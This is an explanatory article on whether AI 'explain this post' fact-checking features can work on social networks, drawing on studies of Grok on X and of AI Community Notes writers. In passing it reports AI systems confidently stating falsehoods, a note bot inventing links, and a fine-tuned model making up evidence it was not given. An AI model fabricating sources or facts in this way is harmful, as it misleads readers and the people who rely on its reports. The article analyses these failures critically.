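# Could an AI "explain this post" fact-checking feature work on a large social network?

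## What an "explain this post" feature is and where one already runs

An "explain this post" feature, or explanation feature for short, is a social network tool that uses a language model to explain a post, add context to it or judge its claims. The best-documented one runs on X, formerly Twitter, where users can ask Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, about posts they see.

On 16 November 2025, an X account that covers Indian cricket posted an "announcement" that VVS Laxman could replace Gautam Gambhir as head coach of India's Test team. The story was believable because India had just lost to South Africa and Gambhir was facing heavy criticism. Several users doubted it and asked Grok to verify it. According to Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, Grok answered correctly, though the site otherwise advises against using Grok to check facts and noted that a simple Google search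 would have worked as well. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) collected requests like "@grok is this true?" from January and February 2026 and measured a median delay of 59 seconds between question and reply.

### Explaining, adding context and judging truth

Users ask an explanation feature for different things, and some are much harder to supply than others. The easiest requests are for basic explanations, such as who is in the picture, what an abbreviation stands for, or what joke the post is making. Most of what these explanations need is in the post or is common knowledge. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sorted 169,137 requests to Grok by purpose and put "Explain this post" in a different category from "Is this true?".

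Even so, the explanations are sometimes wrong. In September 2025 an Indian lawyer posted a clip of a member of parliament reciting a Sanskrit hymn to Shiva, and said that all members should recite the preamble to the constitution like that. When a user asked Grok to summarise what she was reciting, it said she was reciting the preamble and summarised that instead. Alt News's account suggests that Grok relied on the words of the post and not on the clip. Grok has also misread jokes. DW's *Fact check* (2025) reports that in April 2024 Grok took "throwing bricks", a basketball expression for missing shots, literally and told users that police were investigating a player for vandalising homes.

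Adding missing context is a different task, because a post can be accurate and still leave a false impression. Wack and Warren examined 171 corrective notes that X had displayed under posts whose claims Grok judged true. In 98 cases the note disputed the central claim outright. In 64 it objected to something else: 35 notes disputed the framing or the implication, 11 supplied something the post had left out, 10 updated a statement that had once been accurate, and 8 corrected a side detail. A language model sorted the notes, and no human checked the results. To add missing context, a person or a model has to identify what the post leaves out and decide that the omission matters.

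The hardest job is to give a verdict, a judgement that a claim is true, false, mixed or not decidable. A verdict depends on evidence from outside the post, which may not exist yet for a recent event. It also requires choosing which claim to judge. When Wack and Warren had a second AI system, Perplexity, judge only the central claim of posts that Grok had called mixed, it rated 100 of the 167 claims it could resolve as accurate. Much of the difference between "mixed" and "true" may therefore depend on how much weight a side detail gets.

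A feature can endorse a falsehood, or it can raise a false alarm by calling a true claim "false" or "misleading". A user's suspicion is little help in telling whether a post is false. Of the queried posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true. If those verdicts are roughly right, a feature that labeled every queried post false would be wrong about half the time. Tommaso Canetta, who coordinates fact-checking at the European Digital Media Observatory, told DW that chatbots can be useful for very simple checks, but advised against trusting them entirely.

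### Why a language model can be fluent and wrong

A language model is a program that continues text. During training, it processes an enormous amount of writing and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next word or word fragment well. To answer a question, it treats the question as the start of a text and adds one likely fragment at a time until the answer is complete. X's help page describes Grok in much the same terms and warns that it "may confidently provide factually incorrect information".

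The warning follows from how the model generates text. The likely continuation is usually true when the training text repeats a fact thousands of times. But if the fact is obscure or recent, several continuations look equally plausible, and the model produces one of them just as fluently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats these falsehoods as ordinary classification errors. It argues that if a model cannot distinguish incorrect statements from facts, statistical pressure in training will lead it to generate some of the incorrect ones.

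They say a second cause is the way developers grade models, because most of the influential tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of guessing correctly would average *p* points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer lost a point, the expected score of a guess would be *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, and guessing would be better only when *p* was above one half.

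Readers can't reliably spot an AI model's guesses by their wording. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five models with downloadable weights, none of them Grok. They put 142 factual questions to each model twice, once in full and once with the key reference removed, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?". About a third of the responses to the stripped questions were requests for the missing information or refusals to answer. The rest were answers, and only 5.7% of those mentioned that something was missing or stated an assumption about it. Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), so the wording does carry some information. Many social media posts also lack a key reference, such as a ten-second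 clip captioned "He finally admitted it".

The usual remedy is retrieval, which means searching the web or the platform for evidence and giving it to the model before it answers. X says Grok decides in each case whether to search public posts and the web. The search results become part of the model's input, so its answer depends on them as well as on its training. Retrieval lets a model deal with events that happened after its training ended. Good evidence also improves its judgement. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports this result from a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated.

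Curation matters because retrieved material can mislead as well as help. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, an investigation of Grok's replies in June 2025, gives examples of both. When a user-written correction appeared under an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, Grok began citing it about a minute later, and its answers improved. With another fake video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok several times relied on reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN and concluded that the footage seemed real. The reports were accurate accounts of the war, but they could not show whether this clip was genuine.

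Retrieval should also let readers check the answer for themselves, but only 30.4% of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren collected named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

### The two older methods

Before chatbots, platforms relied on people. Professional fact-checkers are journalists or organisations that research claims and publish verdicts with sources, but the work is slow and there are few people to do it. In *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) searched Google for fact-checks of 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours that circulated on Twitter around the 2022 US midterm elections. They found fact-checks for 63 of them (47%). The median fact-check came out four days after the rumour first appeared, and on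 average 79% of the posts spreading a rumour had gone out by then. Fact-checkers covered all nine rumours about statistically improbable results but only 6 of the 32 about people being kept from voting. The United States has more fact-checking organisations than any other country, so results elsewhere are unlikely to be better.

Community Notes, X's own system, uses volunteers instead of professionals. Users write short sourced notes on posts, and other users rate them. A bridging algorithm displays a note under the post, to everyone who sees it, only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Coverage is still low. Of 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in early 2026, Wack and Warren found that 84.4% never received any note, displayed or not, and 3.3% had a displayed one. Many of those posts were accurate and needed no correction, but even among posts that Grok judged false,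 only 7.0% had a displayed note. The median displayed note arrived 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

Community Notes also doesn't help a reader who wrongly doubts a true post, and more volunteers would not change that. Contributors may write that a post is *not* misleading, and they wrote 2,981 such notes on the queried posts, but X's rules allow only notes that call a post misleading to appear under it. Professional fact-checkers seldom help such readers either. Wack and Warren found that 8% of the claims checked by 39 organisations were rated true. Grok is not limited to misleading posts, since it responds to whatever users ask.

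### Where the answer appears

A platform that uses a language model to explain posts has to decide where to show the explanation. The most cautious design is to answer privately, so that only the user who taps an icon or opens a chat sees the answer. Bobek and colleagues point out that most platforms with a built-in assistant, including Instagram with Meta AI, have kept to private conversations. A wrong private answer misleads only one person, but neither the post's author nor anyone better informed can see it and object.

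In the public-reply design, a user tags the chatbot under a post and the answer appears in the thread. According to PolitiFact, answers on X are often shorter than 450 characters, which leaves little room for evidence or qualification. Other readers can see the reply and dispute it. In July 2025, Grok said a video of a car ramming a scooter was from Uttar Pradesh. An Alt News journalist replied with a police statement showing that the incident happened in Jammu, and Grok corrected itself. But the audience is usually tiny. Bobek and colleagues found that the median Grok reply in spring 2025 had 44 impressions, the platform's count of how often a post appears on a screen.

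Private answers and public replies are on-demand explanations, which the model produces only when a user asks. The remaining design is an automatic explanation, a note attached to the post for everyone, which readers see without asking. It reaches people who had no doubts about the post and may need the explanation most. A mistake also reaches all of them, and a false alarm publicly marks an honest author as misleading. X therefore has human users rate proposed Community Notes before displaying them on posts, including notes written by automated accounts known as AI note writers.

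### How X built its feature

Grok launched in November 2023. In May 2024, Social Media Today reported that X was developing a "Grok Analysis" button for expanded posts, and that Musk had said it would eventually provide AI fact-checks of any post. The feature that came out was more modest. On 30 November 2024, xAI co-founder Greg Yang wrote that the company was "very slowly rolling out the grok button" for users to press when "confused by a post" (Kumar, 2024, *Elon Musk's X Working on A Grok Button for X*).

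Two weeks later, xAI announced the button for posts across the home timeline, in the same release that made Grok free for all X users. Wong (2024), in *Musk's xAI to Roll Out New Free Version of Grok-2*, dates the news to 14 December, Universal Time. The company described the button as a way to find relevant context and follow events as they happened, and did not repeat Musk's promise of fact-checks. Soon afterwards, Social Media Today described an "explain this post" icon on every post and, under some posts, Grok-generated questions that users could tap.

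Grok began replying publicly to posts on X in March 2025. The German technology site heise tested the feature on 7 March, as described in *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*, and Bobek and colleagues' data starts on the same day. Users could now tag Grok in someone else's conversation, and many did so to check facts, a use that xAI's announcement had not mentioned. Wack and Warren's 47,899 requests are a 10% sample, which implies that users made nearly half a million requests in two months using just four phrases, such as "is this true".

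Replies seem to have become faster over that time. The median delay was 2.68 minutes across all requests in spring 2025, compared with the 59 seconds that Wack and Warren measured for verification requests in early 2026. Access has since narrowed. By October 2026, only paying Premium subscribers received public replies at times of high demand. Godwin (2026) calls the free tier "pretty limited" in *SpaceXAI's Grok*, a guide to the chatbot (SpaceXAI is its maker's new name).

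## Choosing which posts get an explanation and who sees it

An explanation feature can wait until a user asks about a post, or it can check posts unprompted. If it waits, the platform pays only for explanations that somebody wants, and users do the work of picking out doubtful posts. But Bobek and colleagues found that users asked Grok to verify a post a median of 6.03 hours after it went up, and posts get most of their views in the first hours, according to *The trust consensus paradox*, an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study of Community Notes. A reader who believes a false post also has no reason to ask about it.

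An automatic explanation could appear before most people have seen a post, whereas ISD found that misleading posts waited a median of more than 15 hours for a helpful Community Note. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reports that X is already testing automatic labels for a narrower purpose, tagging posts that may be AI-generated. These labels don't show whether a post is true, since an AI-generated picture can illustrate an accurate report. Automatic verdicts on truth are riskier because, if most posts are not false, a checker has more chances to wrongly flag a post than to catch a false one.

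### Why automatic checking multiplies false alarms

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a checker catches 90% of false posts and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. A platform runs it automatically on 10 million posts, of which 2% are false. The checker catches 180,000 of the 200,000 false posts, but it also flags 490,000 of the 9.8 million true ones. Only about 27% of its 670,000 flags are correct.

Suppose the platform runs the same checker only on 10,000 posts that users doubted, and half of those are false. It catches 4,500 of the 5,000 false posts and wrongly flags 250 of the 5,000 true ones, so about 95% of its flags are correct. The flags are more reliable only because a larger share of the posts it checks are false. Statisticians call this share the base rate.

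If *p* is the share of posts that are false, *s* the share of false posts the checker catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate (the share of true posts it wrongly flags), then the share of alarms that are right is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). For 95% of the automatic version's alarms to be right, as with the on-demand version, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%, or one true post in a thousand.

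When people ask about a post, a verdict of "false" is more reliable than in the automatic run, but a verdict of "true" is less reliable. In the automatic run, the checker labels 9.31 million true posts and 20,000 false ones as true, so 99.8% of its "true" verdicts are right. On the doubted posts, it labels 4,750 true posts and 500 false ones as true, so only about 90% are right.

The example assumes the checker makes errors at the same rates in both settings. Posts that people doubt may well be harder to judge, but even if the false-alarm rate on them were 20%, four times the assumed rate, 82% of the alarms would be right. The automatic run's large advantage is that it catches 40 times as many false posts.

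The value of that advantage depends on how much a false alarm harms readers and the post's author. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) tested a model that identified 90% of false headlines, and found that people believed true headlines less when the model had wrongly labeled them false. A podcast episode from the Australian broadcaster SBS, *How do social media platforms fact-check content, and is it working?* (2026), discusses a case in which Meta made this kind of mistake, flagging correct information about an attack on Kyiv as false.

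### Checking only popular or flagged posts

Instead of checking every post or waiting for users to ask, a platform could automatically check only the posts that many people see. This would save money and focus the checking where a falsehood can do the most harm. It would not make the alarms more reliable, though, unless falsehoods are more common among popular posts. If 2% of widely seen posts are false, the checker from the example would raise 180 correct alarms and 490 false ones for every 10,000 posts it checked, and each false alarm would have a large audience.

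Flags from users are more useful for this purpose because they change the base rate. Since June 2024, X has let any user request a Community Note on a post. If the requests pass a threshold within 24 hours of the post's publication, X shows them to "Top Writers", contributors with a record of writing helpful notes. The threshold depends on the number of requests and the post's views. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (Pilarski and Pröllochs, 2026) studied the system's first eleven months and found that Top Writers wrote notes sooner when X showed them the requests.

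Users made about 5.9 million requests, far more than volunteers could handle. The volunteers wrote 672,732 notes calling a post misleading. Users also tended to make requests about posts that were already prominent. The average request concerned a post with 4.8 million views, compared with 2.2 million for the average note. A feature that relied on flags alone would probably neglect posts with fewer views, and an organised group could flag accurate posts it disliked.

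Questions to Grok can also serve as flags. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, runs a public tracker of the posts that attract the most fact-checking requests. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) puts the number of users making such requests at tens of thousands a day. He strongly advises against trusting a single Grok answer about fast-moving news, but he considers a large number of "is this true" replies a good sign that a post contains "viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim". A post that many people question may therefore be important and true.

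### What people ask Grok

Bobek and colleagues give the most detailed picture of how people use an on-demand feature in public. They sampled Grok's replies on X from 7 March to 28 May 2025, then retrieved the request behind each reply and the post it was about. After they removed incomplete pairs and other bots' replies, they had 169,137 request-reply pairs. They used Gemma 3, a Google model, to sort the requests by purpose.

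| Purpose | Example | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| General information | "Who is in this picture?" | 36.6% |
| Verification | "Is this true?" | 17.8% |
| Debate | "Who is right?" | 12.5% |
| Humour | "Based on my posts, roast me" | 9.9% |
| Understanding particular content | "Explain this post" | 4.4% |

The remaining requests were small talk, image generation, harassment and others that fit no category. The shares are approximate. When two research assistants labeled 500 of the pairs, the model's balanced accuracy against their labels averaged 0.767, where guessing would score 0.5.

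Requests to explain a post were surprisingly rare, given the button's name. Their true share is probably higher, because the sample contains only public replies, and a user who doesn't understand a post can tap the button and read the answer privately.

In the sample, 76.8% of people made only one request, and 1.46% made five or more. These figures somewhat overstate how casual the use was, since a person who asked several times could easily appear in the sample only once. People who appeared more than once used Grok more for debate (18.6% of their requests, against 10.3% for people who appeared once) and less for verification (15% against 20.2%).

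The requests concerned 69,157 different posts, few of which also involved Community Notes. Users had requested a note on 11.2% of the posts, and contributors had written one on 4.9%. X displayed a note on 635, or 0.9%. The overlap was larger for posts that someone had asked Grok to verify, of which 10% received a note and 2.2% had one displayed. After the researchers controlled for popularity and other differences, posts that drew more questions to Grok were not significantly more likely to get a note request or a displayed note. Note writers apparently paid little attention to what people were asking Grok. They could have used these questions as an early signal, because in 85.7% of the cases where a note eventually appeared, someone had already asked Grok about the post.

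### How many doubted posts are true

The base-rate example assumed that half of the doubted posts were false. This roughly matches Wack and Warren's data, in which Grok judged 51.4% of the 19,042 posts with a clear verdict to be true. The researchers had excluded replies and deleted posts. Of all the posts Grok answered about, including those with less definite answers, it judged 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge the rest.

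The result is similar under different ways of counting. Posts that Grok judged false attracted more questions, so the share judged true falls to 46.9% if each request counts separately. Some requests were insincere, such as those that tagged Grok only to mock the post's author. When the researchers excluded requests that a language model had classified as rhetorical or as not being questions, the share of posts judged true rose to 53.2%.

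These figures describe Grok's verdicts, so they don't establish that half of the posts were true, and a systematic error by Grok would distort all of them. As a check, Wack and Warren ran a sample of the posts through Perplexity without including Grok's answers. Where Perplexity reached a conclusion, it matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. If Perplexity was right each time, about a fifth of Grok's "false" verdicts were false alarms, many more than the 5% in the made-up on-demand case. But the two systems may also make the same mistakes, and comparisons with human fact-checkers are less favourable to Grok.

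Still, people who doubt a post seem to be wrong often enough to need a feature that can confirm true posts as readily as it corrects false ones. Community Notes seldom did either, even on popular posts. Among the fifth of queried posts with the most likes, contributors had written a note on 34.4%, but only 6.2% had a displayed note, compared with 3.3% of all queried posts. Grok judged 49.1% of the most-liked fifth true, compared with 54.9% of the least-liked fifth, so popularity was a poor guide to which doubted posts were false.

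### Why Community Notes cannot confirm a true post

The rule that keeps "not misleading" notes off posts is built into the scoring code. Wack and Warren examined the published code in August 2026 and found that both rules that can promote a note to display skip every such note, however good its ratings. The rules that reject notes apply to all notes. AI note writers face the same limit because they must also classify each note as misleading or not misleading, according to X's developer documentation.

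X introduced this restriction in March 2022, when it stopped giving "not misleading" notes a status because raters often marked them unhelpful, saying the post didn't need a note. Later that year it began giving them statuses again, but not "Helpful", the status a note needs to be displayed. X has said it plans to allow that status too. Of the more than 3.1 million notes written up to October 2026, only two "not misleading" notes have "Helpful" status, both from the 2021 pilot.

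Some evidence suggests that users would now welcome notes saying a post is not misleading. On posts that people asked Grok about, 60.6% of the ratings for these notes were "Helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading. These are simple shares of ratings, however, and the bridging algorithm might give a different result.

In the same data, contributors wrote 1,046 "not misleading" notes on posts that Grok classified as true and 1,037 on posts that it classified as false. Raters marked the notes on the supposedly false posts "Helpful" slightly more often (62.2% against 58.6%). Grok may have misclassified some of these posts, but if it was even roughly right, X could not remove the restriction and rely on raw approval to identify the correct notes. It would first need to test whether the bridging algorithm can tell correct notes from incorrect ones.

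Confirming true posts matters because people reject true information as well as accept false information. Wack and Warren cite a meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles by Pfänder and Altay, which found that people were worse at recognising true news than false news. They also cite experiments by Hoes and colleagues in which fact-checks and media literacy advice reduced belief in false claims but also made factual information seem less credible. A platform that only flags false posts could make its users more suspicious in general.

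Labeling only some posts could also make readers too trusting of the rest. In an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Readers may have assumed that someone had checked those and found nothing wrong. If a platform also confirmed true posts, readers would be less likely to take a missing label as approval.

Fact-checkers rarely confirm claims, largely because of how they choose which ones to check. "True" or "Mostly True" verdicts make up 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of those at Snopes, another American fact-checking site. Wisconsin Watch, a local newsroom that answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, found 73.7% of the claims it checked to be true. An on-demand feature resembles Wisconsin Watch because its questions come from people who want to know whether a claim is true.

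### Private and public answers

Meta is trying both private and public answers on Threads, its text-based network. Engadget's *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI* describes a private version in which any user can share a post with the chatbot and ask follow-up questions. In a public test, which began in Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, users can tag the chatbot in a conversation and others can read its reply. The Next Web's *Meta AI arrives in Threads DMs for all users worldwide* (2026) adds that people in the test countries can mute the chatbot's public account but cannot block it.

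A private chat suits someone who wants to understand a post without starting an argument or admitting ignorance. In public, people can question the chatbot just to score a point. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), a study of 182,707 conversations involving Grok from March to October 2025, found that users often called on the chatbot to settle political disputes. One user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates it would choose on competence, capacity and credibility, and Grok gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge". Evidence can't settle a question like that, and a public answer looks like an endorsement by the platform.

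Grok's public replies on X seldom reach many readers, which weakens the argument that one good public answer can help many people. The median Grok reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had very few impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. Migliarini and colleagues estimated that Grok's posts got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than posts by people replying in the same conversations. Their average Grok post had 38.8 likes, which suggests that a few replies become very popular while most go unnoticed. The posts that people ask about are much more prominent, and in early 2026 the typical one had about 4,400 likes.

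On-demand answers therefore reach few of the people who saw the original post, even when they are public. Automatically attached explanations would reach those people, but checking every post would produce far more false alarms than correct ones. A platform could instead check only the posts that users ask about and show each explanation to everyone who sees the post. In the made-up example, this would produce 4,500 correct alarms and only 250 false ones. False posts that nobody questions would still go unchecked, and 250 authors would have a false accusation shown to everyone who reads their true post.

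## Identifying the claim and finding evidence

Once a platform has chosen a post, an explanation feature has to work out what the post claims, find evidence about the claim and decide whether that evidence is good enough to support an answer. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes in detail how one system does this. The two MIT researchers ran an AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and published its code and prompts (the instructions given to its models). The system wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts that users had flagged as possibly misleading.

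The system uses two language models. Grok-4-fast, a cheaper version of Grok, does the research. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then decides whether the post needs a note and, if so, writes it.

A post about kimchi illustrates each step. The website *AI Note Writer* publishes drafts from a different automated account from Li and Bakker's. In one draft from 2026, the account objects that a study "did not show that eating kimchi removes plastics from humans". The study had tested whether a bacterium from kimchi binds tiny plastic particles in the laboratory and in germ-free mice, and the post had evidently claimed more than that. Li and Bakker's trial was over by then, so the steps below apply their instructions to the post rather than record what their system did with it.

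### Reading the post and its thread

The program first combines the post's text, its publication time and the text of any post it quotes or replies to. The models also receive the post's images, or stills from its video. Grok-4-fast then looks up the post on X, identifies the author, and reads the thread and the top comments. It summarizes this in one or two sentences, for example that many commenters consider a senator's claim unverified.

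Comments can save a lot of searching. Someone under the kimchi post may already have linked the study or pointed out that it involved mice. But many commenters can make the same mistake, and an organised group could make an accurate post look doubtful. Li and Bakker use comments for context and search ideas, but require separate sources for the facts.

Some developers can't read the thread so easily. Alex Mahadevan of MediaWise, a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, built a note writer without Grok. In *How this bot compares to other AI Community Notes writers*, he explains that Grok's search tool gives it better access to whole conversations on X than other models have. A model without the thread may miss the conversation that gives a sentence its meaning, and the resulting note is often accurate but irrelevant.

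### Recognising jokes and opinions

Li and Bakker ask the research model to look for signs of parody in the author's name and profile. The system should leave a joke alone if the commenters understand it as one, but the joke may still need a note if many of them take it seriously. The system should also skip posts that are mostly opinion or personal experience, and posts whose claims nobody could verify. For example, "Kimchi has done wonders for my stomach" would get no note, but "Scientists have proved that kimchi flushes plastic out of your body" would go on to the next step.

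AI note writers still get this wrong fairly often. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street, covers 31,464 AI notes from September 2025 to March 2026. When raters marked these notes unhelpful, they most often said the post didn't need a note. They gave this reason in 50.6% of unhelpful ratings, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a pop-culture joke.

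The order of the steps matters. Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes an earlier note writer that at first produced "far too many mediocre/bad notes". He added a filter for sarcastic and rhetorical posts near the end of the process, though he thinks it belongs at the start. An early filter avoids researching posts that will be discarded, but it has to judge each post without the research model's findings on how commenters took it.

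### Choosing the claim

A claim here is a statement that evidence could show to be true or false. Wack and Warren found that 89.8% of the answered requests for Grok to verify a post were about a fact or an event. Another 5% were about whether a picture or recording was genuine, and 4.6% were about whether somebody had really said the quoted words.

Even a short post can contain several claims. The kimchi post implies that a study exists, that the study found kimchi removes plastics from people, and that eating kimchi does this. The study exists, but it didn't test the effect in people, so the second claim is false and the third is still open. If the feature simply answered "false", readers wouldn't know which claim it referred to.

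Li and Bakker instruct the models to focus on the post's main claims and ignore trivial errors, without a separate step for extracting the claim. Young prompts the model to begin by identifying the exact factual assertion, so a developer can check in the answer whether the model picked the right one.

The literal claim is sometimes the wrong one to check. One draft on *AI Note Writer* concerns a post with a screenshot of ChatGPT giving a false answer about the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk. The screenshot was genuine, so checking only its authenticity would have found nothing wrong. The draft therefore corrected the answer itself. Another draft dealt with a claim that the Soviet Union was the first country to legalise homosexuality. Answering it with the fact that France had decriminalised same-sex acts in 1791 first required deciding what "legalised" meant.

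R Street gives an example of this step going wrong. An AI note correctly reported that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about the discussion there. Automated checks are unlikely to catch such a mistake because the note is true and its source supports it, so someone has to compare the note with the point of the post.

### Searching the web and the platform

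Grok-4-fast next searches the web and X. Li and Bakker ask it for sources that refute or confirm the post, each with a link, a publication date where available and a short description of how it bears on the claim. They also ask for outlets from the left, centre and right. This range makes sense for a political note, which needs approval from raters who usually disagree. For the kimchi post, the obvious source is the study, and the actual draft cited it along with a report on the science news site Phys.org.

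A search that repeats the post's own words may mostly find other people repeating the claim. Young planned to switch to keywords because he found that the text of a post is "often biased/confusing for LLMs" (large language models). *GitSearch* (Singh, Jaidka and Kan, 2026) instead directs its searches at gaps in the available information. Its model then writes a full fact-checking article from the results and condenses it into a note.

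Good searches sometimes start from a small detail. One post about the Los Angeles mayoral race gave the wrong dates for a poll. The draft on *AI Note Writer* matched the poll by its sample of 350 likely voters and its 5.2-point margin of error, and found that it was more than two weeks older than the post claimed.

A common failure is finding a source on the right topic that doesn't address the claim. Mahadevan's bot looks for existing verdicts from PolitiFact and other fact-checkers, and searches the wider web if necessary. Before writing, it checks whether the source addresses the post's claim. Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* lists a mismatch as one of the two most common reasons the bot declines to write. The other is that the post isn't about US politics, the bot's only subject. A less strict system might cite the mismatched source, and a reader would have to open the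 link to notice.

### Deciding whether the evidence is enough

GPT-5-mini then reads the post, the summary of its context and the evidence, and chooses one of three outcomes. The conditions in the table come from Li and Bakker, and the kimchi posts are made up.

| Outcome | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Write a note | The evidence clearly shows that the main claims are false or misleading | "A study proved that eating kimchi removes plastics from your body" |
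| No note needed | The post is a joke, an opinion, impossible to verify or accurate | "A kimchi bacterium bound plastic particles in a study of mice" |
| Not enough evidence | The claim is checkable, but the evidence is weak or mixed | "Eating kimchi lowers the amount of plastic in your blood" |

The model must stay silent when it is unsure, so it misses some false posts in order to avoid false alarms. That is sensible for a system that might check millions of mostly true posts. But the middle category is too broad for a feature that answers questions. Someone who doubts a true post needs to learn that it is true, and this system would put that post in the same category as a joke.

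Li and Bakker later checked whether the posts their system had skipped received human notes. Contributors wrote notes on 38.6% of the posts the system had judged not to need one, and X displayed a note on 7.8%. They wrote notes on 45.1% of the posts for which the system had found too little evidence, and X displayed a note on 12.2%. The displayed notes are the better measure of what the system missed, because contributors also write many notes that raters don't find helpful. Some of the evidence may have appeared only after the system had searched.

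People went on to write notes on 94% of the sports posts that the system skipped for lack of evidence and 73% of those about AI-generated content, but on only 33% of those about politics and elections. Li and Bakker suggest that the system sometimes lacked the right tools or sources, even though there was something to correct.

The opposite mistake is to treat a failed search as proof that something didn't happen. Young found this "really difficult" to prevent. His example is the rumour in August 2025 that President Trump had died. A good note would only report, citing Reuters, that Trump was seen golfing on 29 August, whereas a bad one would call the rumour false. In his prompt, Young instructs the model not to mention a lack of evidence unless the cited source does, and a later filter detects notes that describe what did *not* happen.

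This rule has a drawback, because many hoaxes describe events that never happened and that no reliable source has denied. In one case, a post claimed that China's president, Xi Jinping, had demanded a withdrawal at a meeting with Vladimir Putin. The draft on *AI Note Writer* replied that the Chinese foreign ministry's accounts of the meeting did not include the demand. That is relevant, but a ministry chooses what to publish about a private meeting, so the omission is weak evidence that Xi never made the demand.

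The kimchi draft avoided the problem by describing what the study had tested. Saying "Kimchi does not remove plastics from humans" would have gone beyond the evidence.

How often a system produces no note also depends on the model. Mahadevan gave nine models the same 84 packages of evidence, with the same prompt and filters. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced 21 notes that passed, and GPT-5-mini produced 53. The GPT-5-mini notes also had the lowest predicted helpfulness, at 1.28 out of 5, compared with 3.19 for Opus. The samples were small, and the judge was Opus, which may have been biased toward its own notes. Still, the result suggests that some models write notes when a more careful model would not. This matters for Li and Bakker's system, which uses GPT-5-mini to decide whether to write a note, though with separate instructions for that step.

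### Writing and checking the draft

If the decision is to write a note, GPT-5-mini drafts one of fewer than 280 characters. Li and Bakker tell it to explain why the post is misleading, stay neutral, use only the evidence provided and cite at least one link from it. X also requires the length limit and the link. The kimchi draft was 215 characters long, not counting links, and included the bacterium's full Latin name. It had no room to explain why a result in germ-free mice might not apply to people.

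A model can learn the style of a good note without learning to use evidence. Mahadevan trained a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on 3,237 notes that raters had found helpful. The model learned to correct the post directly and end with a link, but when given real evidence, it copied some and made up the rest. Its notes scored 0.55 out of 5 for predicted helpfulness, compared with 2.83 for Opus in the same system, though the scores come from only 11 and 6 notes.

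Li and Bakker's system then checks whether the draft's links are valid, whether the note is short enough, and how it scores on ClaimOpinion, a model X offers for evaluating drafts. A working link only proves that the page exists. Young's program also opens the page and has a Claude model compare its text with the note. For the kimchi draft, the model would look for mentions of the bacterium, the plastic particles and the mice on the page.

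An earlier version of Mahadevan's bot had invented links, so he stopped the model from writing them. The bot now cites only links returned by a real search and discards any draft in which the model has written one itself. This prevents invented links, but Young's check is still useful because a real page may not support the note.

Strict filters also block useful notes. Mahadevan tested his complete bot on 332 posts about US politics that already had notes raters found helpful. The bot wrote six notes. He considers most of the refusals appropriate because the posts were outside the bot's subject, but he had selected them for their political content, so the bot's topic filter seems to have been too narrow.

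He concludes from the same test that retrieval, checks and refusals matter more than the choice of model. The six notes averaged 2.83 out of 5, while Opus without retrieval or filters averaged 2.44 on all 332 posts. But the six posts that passed every filter were probably easier than the rest, so this comparison can't show how much the filters improved the writing.

A draft that passes goes to X, where users rate it. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), a paper on the system for AI note writers, stresses that human contributors still decide which notes appear. On average, raters judged Li and Bakker's notes more favourably than human-written notes.

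A note writer can skip a post without anyone noticing, but a person who taps a button or tags Grok expects a reply. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok declined to judge only 2.1% of the posts it answered about. When an on-demand feature doesn't find enough evidence, it could follow Li and Bakker's rule by saying so, along with what it searched for and what would settle the question.

### Evidence that a bot cannot open

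The kimchi post was fairly easy to check because the decisive source was a published study. Election rumours are harder, as Renée DiResta found when she built an AI note writer for the 2026 US midterm elections. The system looks for requests for notes about US elections, and several models sort the posts, draft notes and check each other's output. DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several election cycles, approves each note before it goes to the raters.

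*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) distinguishes claims about rules from rumours about events. Official websites give the closing times of polling places, the deadlines for ballots and the identification that voters need, so claims about these rules are relatively easy to check if the bot can open the page. But state and local government sites often block automated retrieval.

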